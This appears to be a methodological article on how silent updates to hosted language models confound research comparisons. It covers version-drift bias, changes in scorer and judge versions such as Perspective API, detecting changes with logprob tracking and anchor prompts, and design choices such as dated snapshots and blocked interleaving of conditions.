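A study can become confounded when a team adds a condition late and compares it with control data it already has. Suppose the team collected half its control answers before a switch and half after, then ran a new prompt entirely on the new deployment. The share of answers from the new deployment is 0.5 for the control and 1 for the new prompt, so the comparison is biased by half the shift between deployments.

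Medical researchers face the same problem in platform trials, which let new treatments join while the trial is running. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, explain that using control patients recruited before a treatment joined can bias the comparison if outcomes change over time, for example because standard care improves. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* adds that the risk of bias is greatest when the ratio of treatment to control patients changes during the trial, which corresponds to unequal shares in the formula.

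In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), some prompt conditions ran later than the first collection, and the authors caution that these conditions cannot isolate causal effects. In the second collection, the authors started all of each model's conditions together.

The moral dilemma results in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* suggest how much this can matter, even when the snapshot is the same. On 14 March, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original prompt 14% of the time and to a fuller description of the dilemma 100% of the time, a difference of 86 points. Nine days earlier, it had answered "yes" to the original prompt 30% of the time. Using that earlier result as the control would have reduced the difference to 70 points.

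### When the new deployment changes the effect

If both conditions have the same share $p$ of data from the new deployment, $d$ drops out of the formula but $g$ does not. The observed difference is then $t + gp$, the average of the effects under the old and new deployments, weighted by each deployment's share of the data. Statisticians call $g$ an interaction between condition and deployment.

In the prime-number test of GPT-4, the effect of the prompt depended heavily on the snapshot. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 24 points with the March 2023 snapshot and by almost nothing with the June one. A team that ran both prompts equally often on both snapshots would have found an average effect of about 12 points, which neither snapshot had. If a prompt raised a score by 10 points on one deployment and lowered it by 10 on the other, the average effect in balanced data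 would be zero.

An average like this may suit a product study if the mix of versions matches what users encountered, but it is the wrong quantity for a claim about a specific snapshot.

Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose a switch raises refusals from 30% to 50% in condition A, while condition B starts at 5%. There are at least three ways in which B could have "the same" shift:

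| Same shift in | Refusals in B after the switch |
|---|---|
| Percentage points (+20) | 25% |
| Odds (2.33 times higher) | 11% |
| Proportion (1.67 times higher) | 8% |

If B rises to 25%, there is no interaction in percentage points but a large one in odds. In simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues, a model that assumed equal shifts in odds no longer kept false positives at the planned rate when the shifts were equal in percentage points. A paper that reports "no interaction" therefore needs to state which scale it used.

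### How the bias depends on the model's role

#### Research subjects

When the model is the subject of the study, $d$ is a change in the behaviour under study. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls the problem "version-drift confounding" and gives the example of a before-and-after study that spans a silent update.

Studies of simulated people often compare a model with a fixed set of human answers. The human answers don't come from a deployment, so the team cannot balance the switch across the two sides. If 40% of the simulated answers come from the new model, the apparent gap between model and humans changes by 40% of the difference between the old and new models. A switch could therefore make a simulation look more human even though the original snapshot matched people poorly.

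#### Scoring tools

Lin points out that researchers who use a model as a tool usually care about the text being scored, not the model. The shares in the formula then depend on which version scored each text, not on when the team collected it. A team could collect essays from both conditions side by side all year, but the data would still be fully confounded if it scored the control essays in March and the treatment essays after an upgrade in April.

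Upgrading the scorer would bias the comparison if only one condition received the upgrade, even if the new scorer were more accurate. A newer scorer may not be more accurate, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another as judges, and found a robust improvement at only one step, from the smallest model to the next size up.

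The direction of the shift is also hard to predict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a newer Qwen model scored research proposals about a third of a standard deviation more leniently than its predecessor. With Google's Gemma models, the direction depended on the quality of the proposals. If a treatment improves people's writing, a change of scorer like Gemma's would shift the treatment group's scores differently from the control group's, creating an interaction between treatment and scorer.

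Ranking several systems with one judge can be safer than comparing scores from different judges. *Omni-Persona* (2026) scored the same answers from 11 models with GPT-5.4-mini and then with GPT-5.6-sol. The newer judge gave most models lower scores. The order of the models was fairly stable on one measure, where the two rankings correlated at 0.91, and less stable on another, where they correlated at 0.66.

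The scoring rules also have to match across conditions. *MagTrace* (2026), a project that traces findings about magnetic order through scientific papers, required the same model, settings and scorer in every condition. The team broke this rule twice during development, and each time a conclusion changed without any error message. In one case, only one condition had to report a temperature, and the scorer skipped the temperature check when that field was empty, so leaving it out could only raise the other conditions' scores. A new deployment that left a field empty more often could also score higher if the scorer skipped checks on empty fields.

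#### Conversation partners

The full formula applies when participants in both conditions talk to a model. If the control group has no model, as when students revise on their own, a switch can't directly affect its results, so the shift $d$ is zero and the whole change appears in $g$. With random assignment throughout, the study gives a fair estimate of the average effect of the versions the treatment group used, but not of either version alone.

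*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, had replaced its original model with a retrained one by the fifth week. The researchers saw the change as an opportunity to compare the two versions, and asked participants at the end whether they had noticed a difference. But participants who stayed throughout used the original first and the new version later, so the comparison is fully confounded with time in the trial. People who were losing interest by week five could have missed an improvement, or blamed the new model for their boredom.

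### The toxicity scorer that changed

One of the best-documented cases involves Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. Jigsaw retrained the model behind it without offering fixed versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş et al., 2023) tested how this had affected published results by rescoring the same texts.

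One of their tests used HELM, a public benchmark that had covered 37 language models. HELM kept each model's original toxicity score, so models added at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective. The models were the conditions being compared, and the version of Perspective was a confound.

Rescoring everything in April 2023 changed the scores of 13 models on the main measure, the share of outputs counted as toxic, and produced 24 changes in ranking. More models changed rank than changed score because a model can change rank when others pass it.

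| Model | Original toxic share | Rescored toxic share | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | Up 12, from 35th to 23rd |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | Up 5 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | Down 3 |
| Anthropic's model | 0.093 | 0.095 | Down 5 |

Most of these score changes are small, but many models had such similar scores that a small change could move one several places in the ranking. The benchmark was less than six months old.

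Pozzobon and colleagues also found an interaction when they rescored the outputs of six methods, most of them designed to make language models less toxic. The scores did not all shift by the same amount. Compared with the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic than it had originally, and DAPT looked less toxic. Subtracting a single constant from the old scores would therefore not have made the comparison fair.

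Many studies also mixed scorer versions by selecting "toxic" prompts using published scores and then scoring the models' replies with the current version. The newer version classified 11,676 prompts in the dataset as toxic, down from 21,744, so many of the selected prompts no longer qualified. Mixing versions made models look less toxic than using the same version for both prompts and replies.

Rescoring put all the texts on the same scale, but it does not prove that the newer version judged toxicity better. Rescoring was possible only because other researchers had published or shared the original texts and the service was still running. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 140 of which used it as a measuring tool. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will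 remain active until 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but after the shutdown researchers will not be able to score new texts with Perspective and compare them with old results.

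## How can researchers detect that a deployment has changed?

Researchers can correct for a switch only if they know when it happened. They can find most changes of model name, region or settings by logging every request. To catch a silent update, they also have to repeat the same prompts and test whether the answers have changed.

### What to record with each request

OpenAI's API has two main request formats, Responses and the older Chat Completions. On its *Create chat completion* page, OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects. Both return details that a script loses if it saves only the text of the answer.

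| What to record | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Requested and returned model names | A moved alias or a fallback to a mini model | Whether the model changed under the same name |
| Endpoint, deployment name and region | A switch by the team or its software | Where a global deployment ran the model |
| Time sent and time received | The date of a change, slower answers | Whether load or a new model caused a delay |
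| Full prompt and settings | A change in the team's own code | Hidden system prompts |
| Token counts | Longer answers or more hidden reasoning | Why the length changed |
| Finish reason and filter result | Answers that the service cut short or blocked | Whether the filter or the model changed |
| Request identifier | The exact request, if the provider investigates | Which model answered |

The returned model name is the most useful of these, but only if it is specific. If OpenAI changed the model behind an undated name such as gpt-6-astra, the returned name would stay the same.

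The Responses API also reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens and the reason an answer is incomplete, which a team can use to spot empty answers from reasoning models. For GPT-5.6 and later models, a team can also ask OpenAI to compare a request with an earlier one and explain why it could not reuse stored work. One possible reason is "model_changed", but OpenAI's *Get a model response* page does not define it, so it is not a dependable sign of a silent update.

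Other details arrive in the response headers. OpenAI includes a request identifier, the processing time and "openai-version", which is the version of the programming interface (currently 2020-10-01), not the model snapshot. Azure returns a region header, x-ms-region, which Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service* (2024), a blog post about logging, describes as useful. For a global deployment, this may not be the region where the model ran.

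Some teams send requests through a gateway, a program that distributes them among several deployments. According to *Response Headers*, the LiteLLM gateway reports how many times it retried each request and how many times it fell back to another deployment. A team that saves these counts can find which answers came from a mini model after the main deployment reached its quota.

### The system fingerprint

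For several years, system_fingerprint seemed the best field for detecting silent updates. OpenAI (2023) described it as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Chat* reference page still lists the field for Chat Completions but marks it as deprecated, and the Responses format does not include it. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that Microsoft documents the field for chat completions on Azure and that it can be empty.

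The system fingerprint was never a reliable test of whether the model had changed. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user sent four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo and got one fingerprint three times and another once. The dated snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 returned the same two fingerprints in the same proportions. OpenAI was probably running more than one configuration at once, so a different fingerprint on a later day does not prove that anything changed. Some models returned no fingerprint, as another user showed for an older snapshot in *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*.

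An unchanged fingerprint does not prove that a deployment is stable either. In the forum test of GPT-3.5 Turbo from two locations, the answers differed although the fingerprint was the same. The field is worth saving where it is still available, and a value that has never appeared before is a good reason to run further tests.

### Anchor prompts

Researchers can check for changes by repeating a fixed set of prompts, called anchor prompts, throughout a study. If the answers change by more than their usual variation, the deployment or the team's own software has probably changed.

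*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* used this approach with 12 models, asking them over 12,000 questions almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. These came from 573 questions written for the study, each asked in 22 ways, for example with a statement of the user's political party in front. The study also asked 32 questions from existing tests every week.

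| Type | Number of questions | Should the answers change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 158 | No, unless the model changes | The date of the election |
| Exogenous | 415 | Possibly, as the campaign develops | Which candidate voters trust on the economy |
| Baseline | 32 | No, and they have nothing to do with the election | Mathematics and medical questions |

These types help separate changes in the model from changes in the world. If a model with web access changes only its exogenous answers, the news may be the cause. If its baseline answers change too, the cause is more likely the model or the software around it. Most of the models in the study had no web access, so the news could not directly affect their answers.

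The answers were too varied for simple scoring, so the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they measured how far each day's embedding was from the average embedding for the whole study, then averaged these distances across similar questions.

GPT-4o's distances jumped on 2 October, and no other model's distances jumped that day. OpenAI moved the gpt-4o alias from the May 2024 snapshot to the August one between 2 and 3 October. This is good evidence that anchor prompts can detect a change of snapshot, even within one model family.

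However, if a model changes exactly halfway through a study, the old and new answers are equally far from the average for the whole study, so the change may not appear as a step. In this study, the halfway point was around 17 September. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline from the first week or two avoids this problem.

Anchor prompts on this scale are also expensive. The study cost about $33,000, on top of $11,300 in free credit from OpenAI and Google. A team that only wants to monitor its own deployment needs far fewer questions.

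### Steps that several providers share

The election study also found unexplained, abrupt changes on 3 and 24 September. The first affected several Claude and GPT models but not Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was prominent in answers to questions asking for predictions and less so in answers to questions about the election process. The changes in wording were small. Before 3 September, a typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet began by saying that accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, it began with an apology.

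A change in the researchers' own software, which sent the same questions to every provider, is a more likely explanation than OpenAI and Anthropic both changing their models on the same day. That would be quite a coincidence, especially as the study used dated snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. The software explanation is an inference and does not appear in the paper. It has some support because, according to a footnote, the study's Perplexity model changed version on 3 September, so at least one part of the setup was different from that day. However, Gemini's results show no step, which counts against a change that affected every request equally.

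The researchers did trace another problem to their 128-token limit on answers, which they had set to save money. Models with web access often reached the limit before answering the question. In mid-October, more of GPT-4o's web-assisted answers were incomplete, which may have caused a sudden shift in its results that did not appear without web access.

A team can test whether its own code caused an apparent change by sending its anchor prompts to a second model through the same code. The best choice is a small open model running on the team's own computer, because nobody else can update it. If its answers change on the same day as GPT's, the fault is probably in the team's code. Saving the exact text of every request makes the fault easier to find.

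### Log probability tracking

Logprobs show how likely several tokens were, not just which one the service drew. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes very cheaply. They send the single letter "x", ask for one output token and save the logprobs of the most likely tokens. They repeat the request several times because nondeterminism makes the logprobs fluctuate slightly.

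To compare two batches of requests, they average each token's logprob within each batch. The test statistic is the average size of the differences:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens in the two batches, and $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the first and second batch. If a token is missing from one response, the method gives it the lowest logprob in that response.

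Suppose the only tokens are "yes" and "no", and their probabilities move from 80% and 20% to 70% and 30%. The logprob of "yes" falls from −0.22 to −0.36, and the logprob of "no" rises from −1.61 to −1.20. The differences are about 0.13 and 0.41, so $S$ is about 0.27.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce an $S$ this large. The researcher pools the responses from both batches, splits them at random into two new batches of the original sizes, calculates $S$ again, and repeats this many times. If the deployment has not changed, the original $S$ should be typical of the values from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the original.

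### Suspected changes at OpenAI and Azure

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined monitoring time | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 years | 37 |

The combined time is the total across all of a provider's endpoints, so Azure's 1.6 years come from four endpoints at about five months each. At least one of the two suspected changes was on a GPT-4o endpoint.

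Two events in such a short time give only a rough estimate of how often Azure changes its deployments. If changes happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.15 to 4.5 changes per endpoint per year. For OpenAI, finding no changes in 6.9 years is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.5 per year. The ranges overlap, so the results are at most weak evidence that Azure is less stable.

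The threshold for flagging a change was also high. $S$ had to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the returned tokens rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The absence of alarms on OpenAI's endpoints is therefore evidence against large, sudden changes, but smaller ones could have gone undetected.

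Most of these changes are unconfirmed. Of four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't identify a cause, because new weights, a new system prompt and different chips can all alter the logprobs. In one case, the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, which probably reflected a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text.

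A test that checks only the first token can also miss changes that appear later in an answer. For example, if a provider made the model more likely to stop early, the answers could become shorter while the first token stayed the same.

### Stable logprobs and daily cycles

One of the stable OpenAI endpoints was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which was monitored from June to December 2025. Tschisgale and Wulff reported daily and weekly cycles in the same snapshot's physics scores during part of that period. There are statistical reasons to doubt those cycles, but the stable logprobs do not disprove them.

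The monitor compares the latest 24 hourly samples with the previous 24. Each window covers a whole day, so a regular daily cycle affects the logprobs in both equally and mostly cancels out. A weekly cycle could leave a small difference between neighbouring days, but it would probably fall below the threshold of 1.0. The two studies also measured different outputs, and a change that affects a long answer about electrical circuits may not affect the first token after "x".

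A researcher could run a better test with the hourly data by grouping the logprobs by time of day and checking whether those from 3 a.m. differ consistently from those from 3 p.m. across many days.

Comparing neighbouring days can also miss slow drift. If a model changes slightly each day for two months, its outputs will differ little from one day to the next, even if the last day's differ a lot from the first day's. A team should therefore compare new data with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous day's data.

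### Comparing whole answers

Model equality testing works on ordinary text, so it does not need logprobs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. The test statistic is

$$W_{old} + W_{new} - 2B$$

where $W_{old}$ is the average number of matches between two old answers, $W_{new}$ is the same for two new answers, and $B$ is the average for one old and one new answer. If two old answers match at 30 positions on average, two new ones also match at 30, and an old and a new answer match at only 20, the statistic is 20. If nothing has changed, it should be close to zero. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

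In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights, about three-quarters of the time. It was better at detecting a swap to a completely different model. Among 13 models, five from OpenAI, it detected every swap in every simulation except some within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released.

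OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4o or GPT-5, so researchers can't use methods that need a local copy of the model, such as the rank-based test in *DiFR* (2025). They can still compare a model's current answers with answers they stored earlier.

The third option is to rerun a benchmark (a set of questions with known answers) and compare the scores. Chauvin and colleagues tested all three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

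| Method | What the service must return | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between logprob tracking and the benchmark is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap, but logprob tracking is far cheaper. It also detected much smaller changes. It could reliably detect the removal of one in 1,024 of a model's weights, whereas the benchmark could do so only when one in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when half were.

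Model equality testing did worse here than in the original simulations because many of the alterations were much smaller. It is probably still sensitive enough for a researcher who wants to know whether Azure has replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, since that does not require detecting the loss of one weight in a thousand.

Benchmark results are easy to interpret. A fall from 80% to 60% shows how much worse the model has become at a task, while an $S$ of 1.3 does not. A benchmark of the study's own tasks is better still, because an easily detected change may not affect the outcome the team cares about. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob tracking as a cheap first check that prompts a more thorough test when it detects a change.

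Scoring each type of task separately also helps. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) compared several Claude models on 25 programming prompts. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, while answers that had to follow a strict data format changed more, which an overall score could have hidden. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts the approach behind model equality testing to study how agents choose between software tools.

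### What is possible without logprobs

OpenAI's Responses format can return logprobs for up to 20 tokens at each position, but only if the script requests them. OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models may not support all the same settings, so a team should send a test request before relying on logprobs. According to OpenAI's documentation, the lowest output limit a Responses request can set is 16 tokens. At the prices used for the table above, 16 tokens an hour would cost about $1.70 a year.

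If logprobs are unavailable, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap alternative that uses only the model's output. It relies on "border inputs", which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, even a very small change to the model can break the tie. A prompt that used to produce "know" half the time and "have" the other half may then produce "know" every time.

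To find such prompts, the authors send many short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. They then collect 50 answers to each of five of these border inputs as a reference, and three more per prompt at each later check. If two tokens are exactly tied, three answers will all match a quarter of the time by chance, so one prompt is not enough. The chance that this happens with all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

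In tests on altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The closest other text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, which redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

Border inputs are harder to use with newer GPT models for two reasons. The method works best at temperature zero, which GPT-5 users can't set. These models also produce hidden reasoning, so the first visible token comes after many tokens that the researcher can't see. Chauvin and colleagues could not use the method on two endpoints because of hidden reasoning. With such models, a team can use anchor prompts with short answers and compare how often each answer occurs, or use model equality testing on longer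 answers. The number of reasoning tokens is another useful signal.

### How many anchor answers are enough?

Suppose a model answers "yes" to an anchor prompt 70% of the time. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of "yes" answers before and after the change, the number of answers it needs from each period is approximately

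$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 7.85 follows from the chosen detection chance and false-alarm risk.

| Change in "yes" answers | Answers needed from each period |
|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 91 |
| 70% to 60% | 354 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,374 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. How small a change the test needs to detect depends on the study. If a shift of five points could alter the conclusion, a test with 91 answers per period will usually miss it, and a result of "no significant change" would do little to rule it out.

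It is generally better to spread the answers over several prompts, such as 18 answers to each of 20 prompts, because a change may affect only some topics. But pooling the answers can hide a change. If "yes" becomes more common for ten prompts and less common for the other ten, the overall share may stay at 70%. A better statistic is the average absolute change per prompt, assessed with a permutation test that shuffles old and new answers within each prompt.

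### False alarms from repeated testing

If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team that runs one independent test a day for 90 days on an unchanged model should expect four or five false alarms and has a 99% chance of at least one. Chauvin and colleagues collected over 1.7 million responses at hourly intervals, which helps explain why they required 12 standard deviations.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 90 tests, each p-value must then be below about 0.0006. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% on any given day, the team would need about 830 answers from each period instead of 354.

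A cheaper approach is to collect a fresh batch after every alarm and accept the change only if the second test agrees. Two independent tests at the 5% level would both give a false alarm only once in 400 attempts on average. But tests that share a baseline are not fully independent. If the baseline contained too many "yes" answers by chance, later batches would tend to show a fall even if the deployment had not changed. The baseline should therefore be much larger than the daily batches.

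Small lasting changes are easier to find by adding up evidence over several days. Chauvin and colleagues mention one such method, the CUSUM chart, as a possible improvement on their own. To look for a fall, a team keeps a running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \mu - x_t - k)$$

where $x_t$ is the result on day $t$, $\mu$ is the baseline average and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. On normal days the total tends to stay near zero. After a lasting fall it grows, and the team investigates when it passes a set limit.

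If a model normally answers "yes" 70% of the time and researchers collect 100 answers a day, the standard deviation of the daily percentage is about 4.6 points. If the rate falls to 65%, a test on a single day's answers has only about a 19% chance of detecting the drop. A CUSUM chart with an allowance of 2.3 points and a limit of 23 points would detect it after about nine days on average. If the model had not changed, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 940 days. Adding a second chart to detect rises would double the false alarms.

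After an alarm, the team can estimate the date of the change by trying every possible split into before and after and choosing the one with the largest difference. An ordinary p-value for that split would be too small because the search picks out the most extreme date. To correct for this, the team can repeatedly shuffle the order of the days, rerun the whole search each time, and compare the largest difference in the real data with those from the shuffled data. This test assumes that the days are independent of each other.

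All these calculations treat the answers from one day as independent draws, which may be too optimistic. The fixed GPT-4o snapshot whose answers to a moral dilemma shifted within nine days would have set off most of these alarms. If results vary more between days than within them, a test that shuffles individual answers will give too many false alarms. Chishti and colleagues had a similar problem when one database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspected a silent change, but with only three to five runs per prompt, ordinary variation could also explain the failure. A baseline of one or two weeks lets a team measure the variation between days and use it to set limits.

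## How can a study be designed to withstand a switch?

A research team can't stop a provider from retiring a model, but it can arrange its data collection so that a switch does little damage. The team first has to decide whether to use a hosted model at all.

### Hosted models and open weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so researchers can download a copy that no one else can change. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that psychologists should prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. A workshop page by the same four researchers, *Ethical and Reproducible use of Large Language Models for Data Analysis* (Crockett, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2026), adds that psychology lags behind other social sciences in dealing with the risks of commercial models.

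Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating or comparing language models. Their reasons are that a closed model can change or disappear, that outsiders can't separate its behaviour from the effects of the filters and hidden prompts around it, and that too little information is available about its output probabilities. A closed model can still show that a behaviour is possible, or produce something that people can check, such as a mathematical proof.

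The main arguments for hosted models are capability, cost and relevance. Researchers disagree about capability. Michaelov and colleagues say that reported performance alone is generally a poor reason to choose a closed model, because the comparisons behind it are unreliable. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* (Dunn, Schultz and Musser, 2026) notes that closed models often perform better and does not advise against them in general. A team that needs a model to code text can test both kinds on its own human-coded examples. If the open model agrees with the coders about as well, the team has little reason to risk losing access to a hosted one.

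Hosted models don't require the expensive hardware and technical skill that running a large open model can take. The strongest argument for using them is relevance, since a study of how ChatGPT affects its users has to use ChatGPT. Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on the social effects of AI should generally examine the systems people use.

Researchers can also pay another company to run an open model, but that company can change its service too. In December 2024, Databricks replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B on its pay-per-token endpoints. Microsoft scheduled several of the DeepSeek models it hosts for retirement in July 2026. Michaelov and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that such hosting resolves the problem of changing versions. If the host changes or retires the model, a team can still download the original weights and continue elsewhere, although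 it should test the new setup because different hardware or compression can change the answers.

An archived model also needs working software. Dunn and colleagues cite an attempt to install 98 published biology tools, 28% of which could not be installed at all. A team that relies on open weights should therefore also save the software that runs them.

### Checking dates and choosing a snapshot

A team choosing a hosted model should check whether the model will be retired before the study is finished, including any revisions after peer review. If a reviewer asks for another condition, the team will need to rerun the control alongside it, which is impossible once the model has been retired.

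A model can be retired soon after a study starts. According to Private DevOps, OpenAI announced in June that it would remove gpt-5-2025-08-07 from its API on 11 December 2026. Microsoft's June schedule listed 6 February 2027 as the retirement date for the same snapshot on Azure. A study starting on 7 December would therefore have four days on OpenAI's API, or about two months on Azure if the model had already been deployed in the study's subscription.

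A newer model can retire before an older one. In that schedule, Microsoft gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about a year each, so both were due to retire before the older GPT-5.1, which had until 15 May 2027. These dates can change, so the team should recheck them before data collection starts and regularly during it. On OpenAI's API, the label "active" only means that OpenAI has not announced a retirement date.

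If a study makes a claim about a particular model, the team should call a dated snapshot. Switching to the model's alias when that snapshot nears retirement is not safe for a study, because the alias can later be pointed to a different snapshot. In the OpenAI forum post *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether this kind of migration was safe, in that case from gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 to gpt-5-mini.

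### Stopping or upgrading at retirement

On Azure, the team also has to choose whether data collection should stop at retirement (NoAutoUpgrade) or continue on a different model.

Suppose a study plans 400 answers per condition over 20 days and the model retires after day 16. If collection stops, the team has 320 answers per condition and its standard errors are about 12% larger than planned. If the deployment upgrades, the team gets all 400 answers, but a fifth of them come from another model.

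For most studies, NoAutoUpgrade is the better choice because failed requests are obvious, whereas an upgraded deployment can go on producing plausible answers for weeks. The team could discard the answers produced after an upgrade, but only if someone notices the change and can date it. With NoAutoUpgrade, a team that wants to continue can move to a new model on a date it chooses.

Live studies with people are harder because a failure could cut off participants who depend on a chatbot for support. The team should move these studies to a replacement model before the retirement date, and an automatic upgrade may be a sensible backup if nobody can monitor the service. Upgrades might also be acceptable in a study of a product as people normally use it.

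*Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends manual upgrades for high-risk applications and automatic ones for less important work. Most research counts as high-risk, since an unnoticed upgrade can invalidate the result. Nagvekar also warns against changing the model and the API version together, because either change can break an application. In late 2025, Azure's command-line tool could display the upgrade setting but not change it, so teams had to use the web portal, PowerShell or a direct API request.

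### Mixing the conditions over time

Interleaving means running the conditions alongside each other, so that a switch affects them all at the same point. Blocking keeps the mix of conditions even by dividing the calls into small blocks, each containing the same number of calls from every condition in shuffled order.

In the schedule below, conditions A and B each need 400 answers over 20 weekdays. Each day has ten blocks of four calls, and the table shows the order of calls in each day's first block. The script draws a new random order for each of the other nine blocks.

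| Week | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABBA | BABA | AABB | BAAB | ABAB |
| 2 | BBAA | ABBA | ABAB | BBAA | BAAB |
| 3 | BAAB | AABB | BABA | ABBA | BBAA |
| 4 | ABAB | BAAB | BBAA | BABA | AABB |

If the deployment switches after day 7, each condition has 140 answers from the old deployment and 260 from the new one. The split is also the same for both conditions if the switch comes after any other complete day. The worst moment for a switch is halfway through a block such as AABB, when one condition gets two more of its 400 answers from the old deployment than the other does.

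The next table applies the bias formula to four schedules, assuming the switch raises the outcome by 20 percentage points in both conditions and comes at the worst possible time.

| Schedule | Largest false difference |
|---|---|
| A for two weeks, then B for two weeks | 20 points |
| A and B in alternate weeks | 10 points |
| A and B on alternate weekdays | 2 points |
| Random blocks of four calls | 0.1 points |

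Shuffling all 800 calls without blocks would also be fair on average, but with a switch halfway through, chance would typically create a false difference of about 0.7 points.

Blocking works only if all calls wait in the same queue. When a long prompt uses up the quota, the script should pause both conditions. If the team needs two deployments to get enough capacity, it should send complete blocks to each. If the study uses several scenarios, each scenario should appear equally often in both conditions within a day. In a study with human participants, software can assign people to conditions in blocks as they arrive and hide upcoming assignments from staff.

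Interleaving can't protect a comparison between a model and existing human data, or one between the same people before and after a course. In those cases the team has to keep the model fixed or, if the model only scores texts, score all the texts together later.

Many studies of models don't need four weeks. At 500 tokens per call, 800 calls use 400,000 tokens, which takes less than four minutes at a limit of 120,000 tokens a minute. Collecting data over a shorter period makes a switch during the study less likely. But data from a single session may be unrepresentative, since even a fixed snapshot's answers can shift within days. Running complete blocks on several days is a reasonable compromise.

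### Building an anchor set

Anchor prompts should resemble the study's own prompts so that the team can detect changes that could affect its outcome. About 20 is practical for a small study. Most should have short answers that a script can score, and some should test for refusals or formatting errors. A prompt that the model answers the same way 99% of the time can reveal a broken format but may miss a modest change in the model's preferences. If the model scores text, the anchors should include texts that people have already coded.

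Chishti and colleagues group test prompts by type of risk and set a separate limit for each group, such as a 95% pass rate for database code. They admit they chose the limits in their own tests by intuition. A research team can do better by basing its limits on the normal variation in the first week or two of anchor answers.

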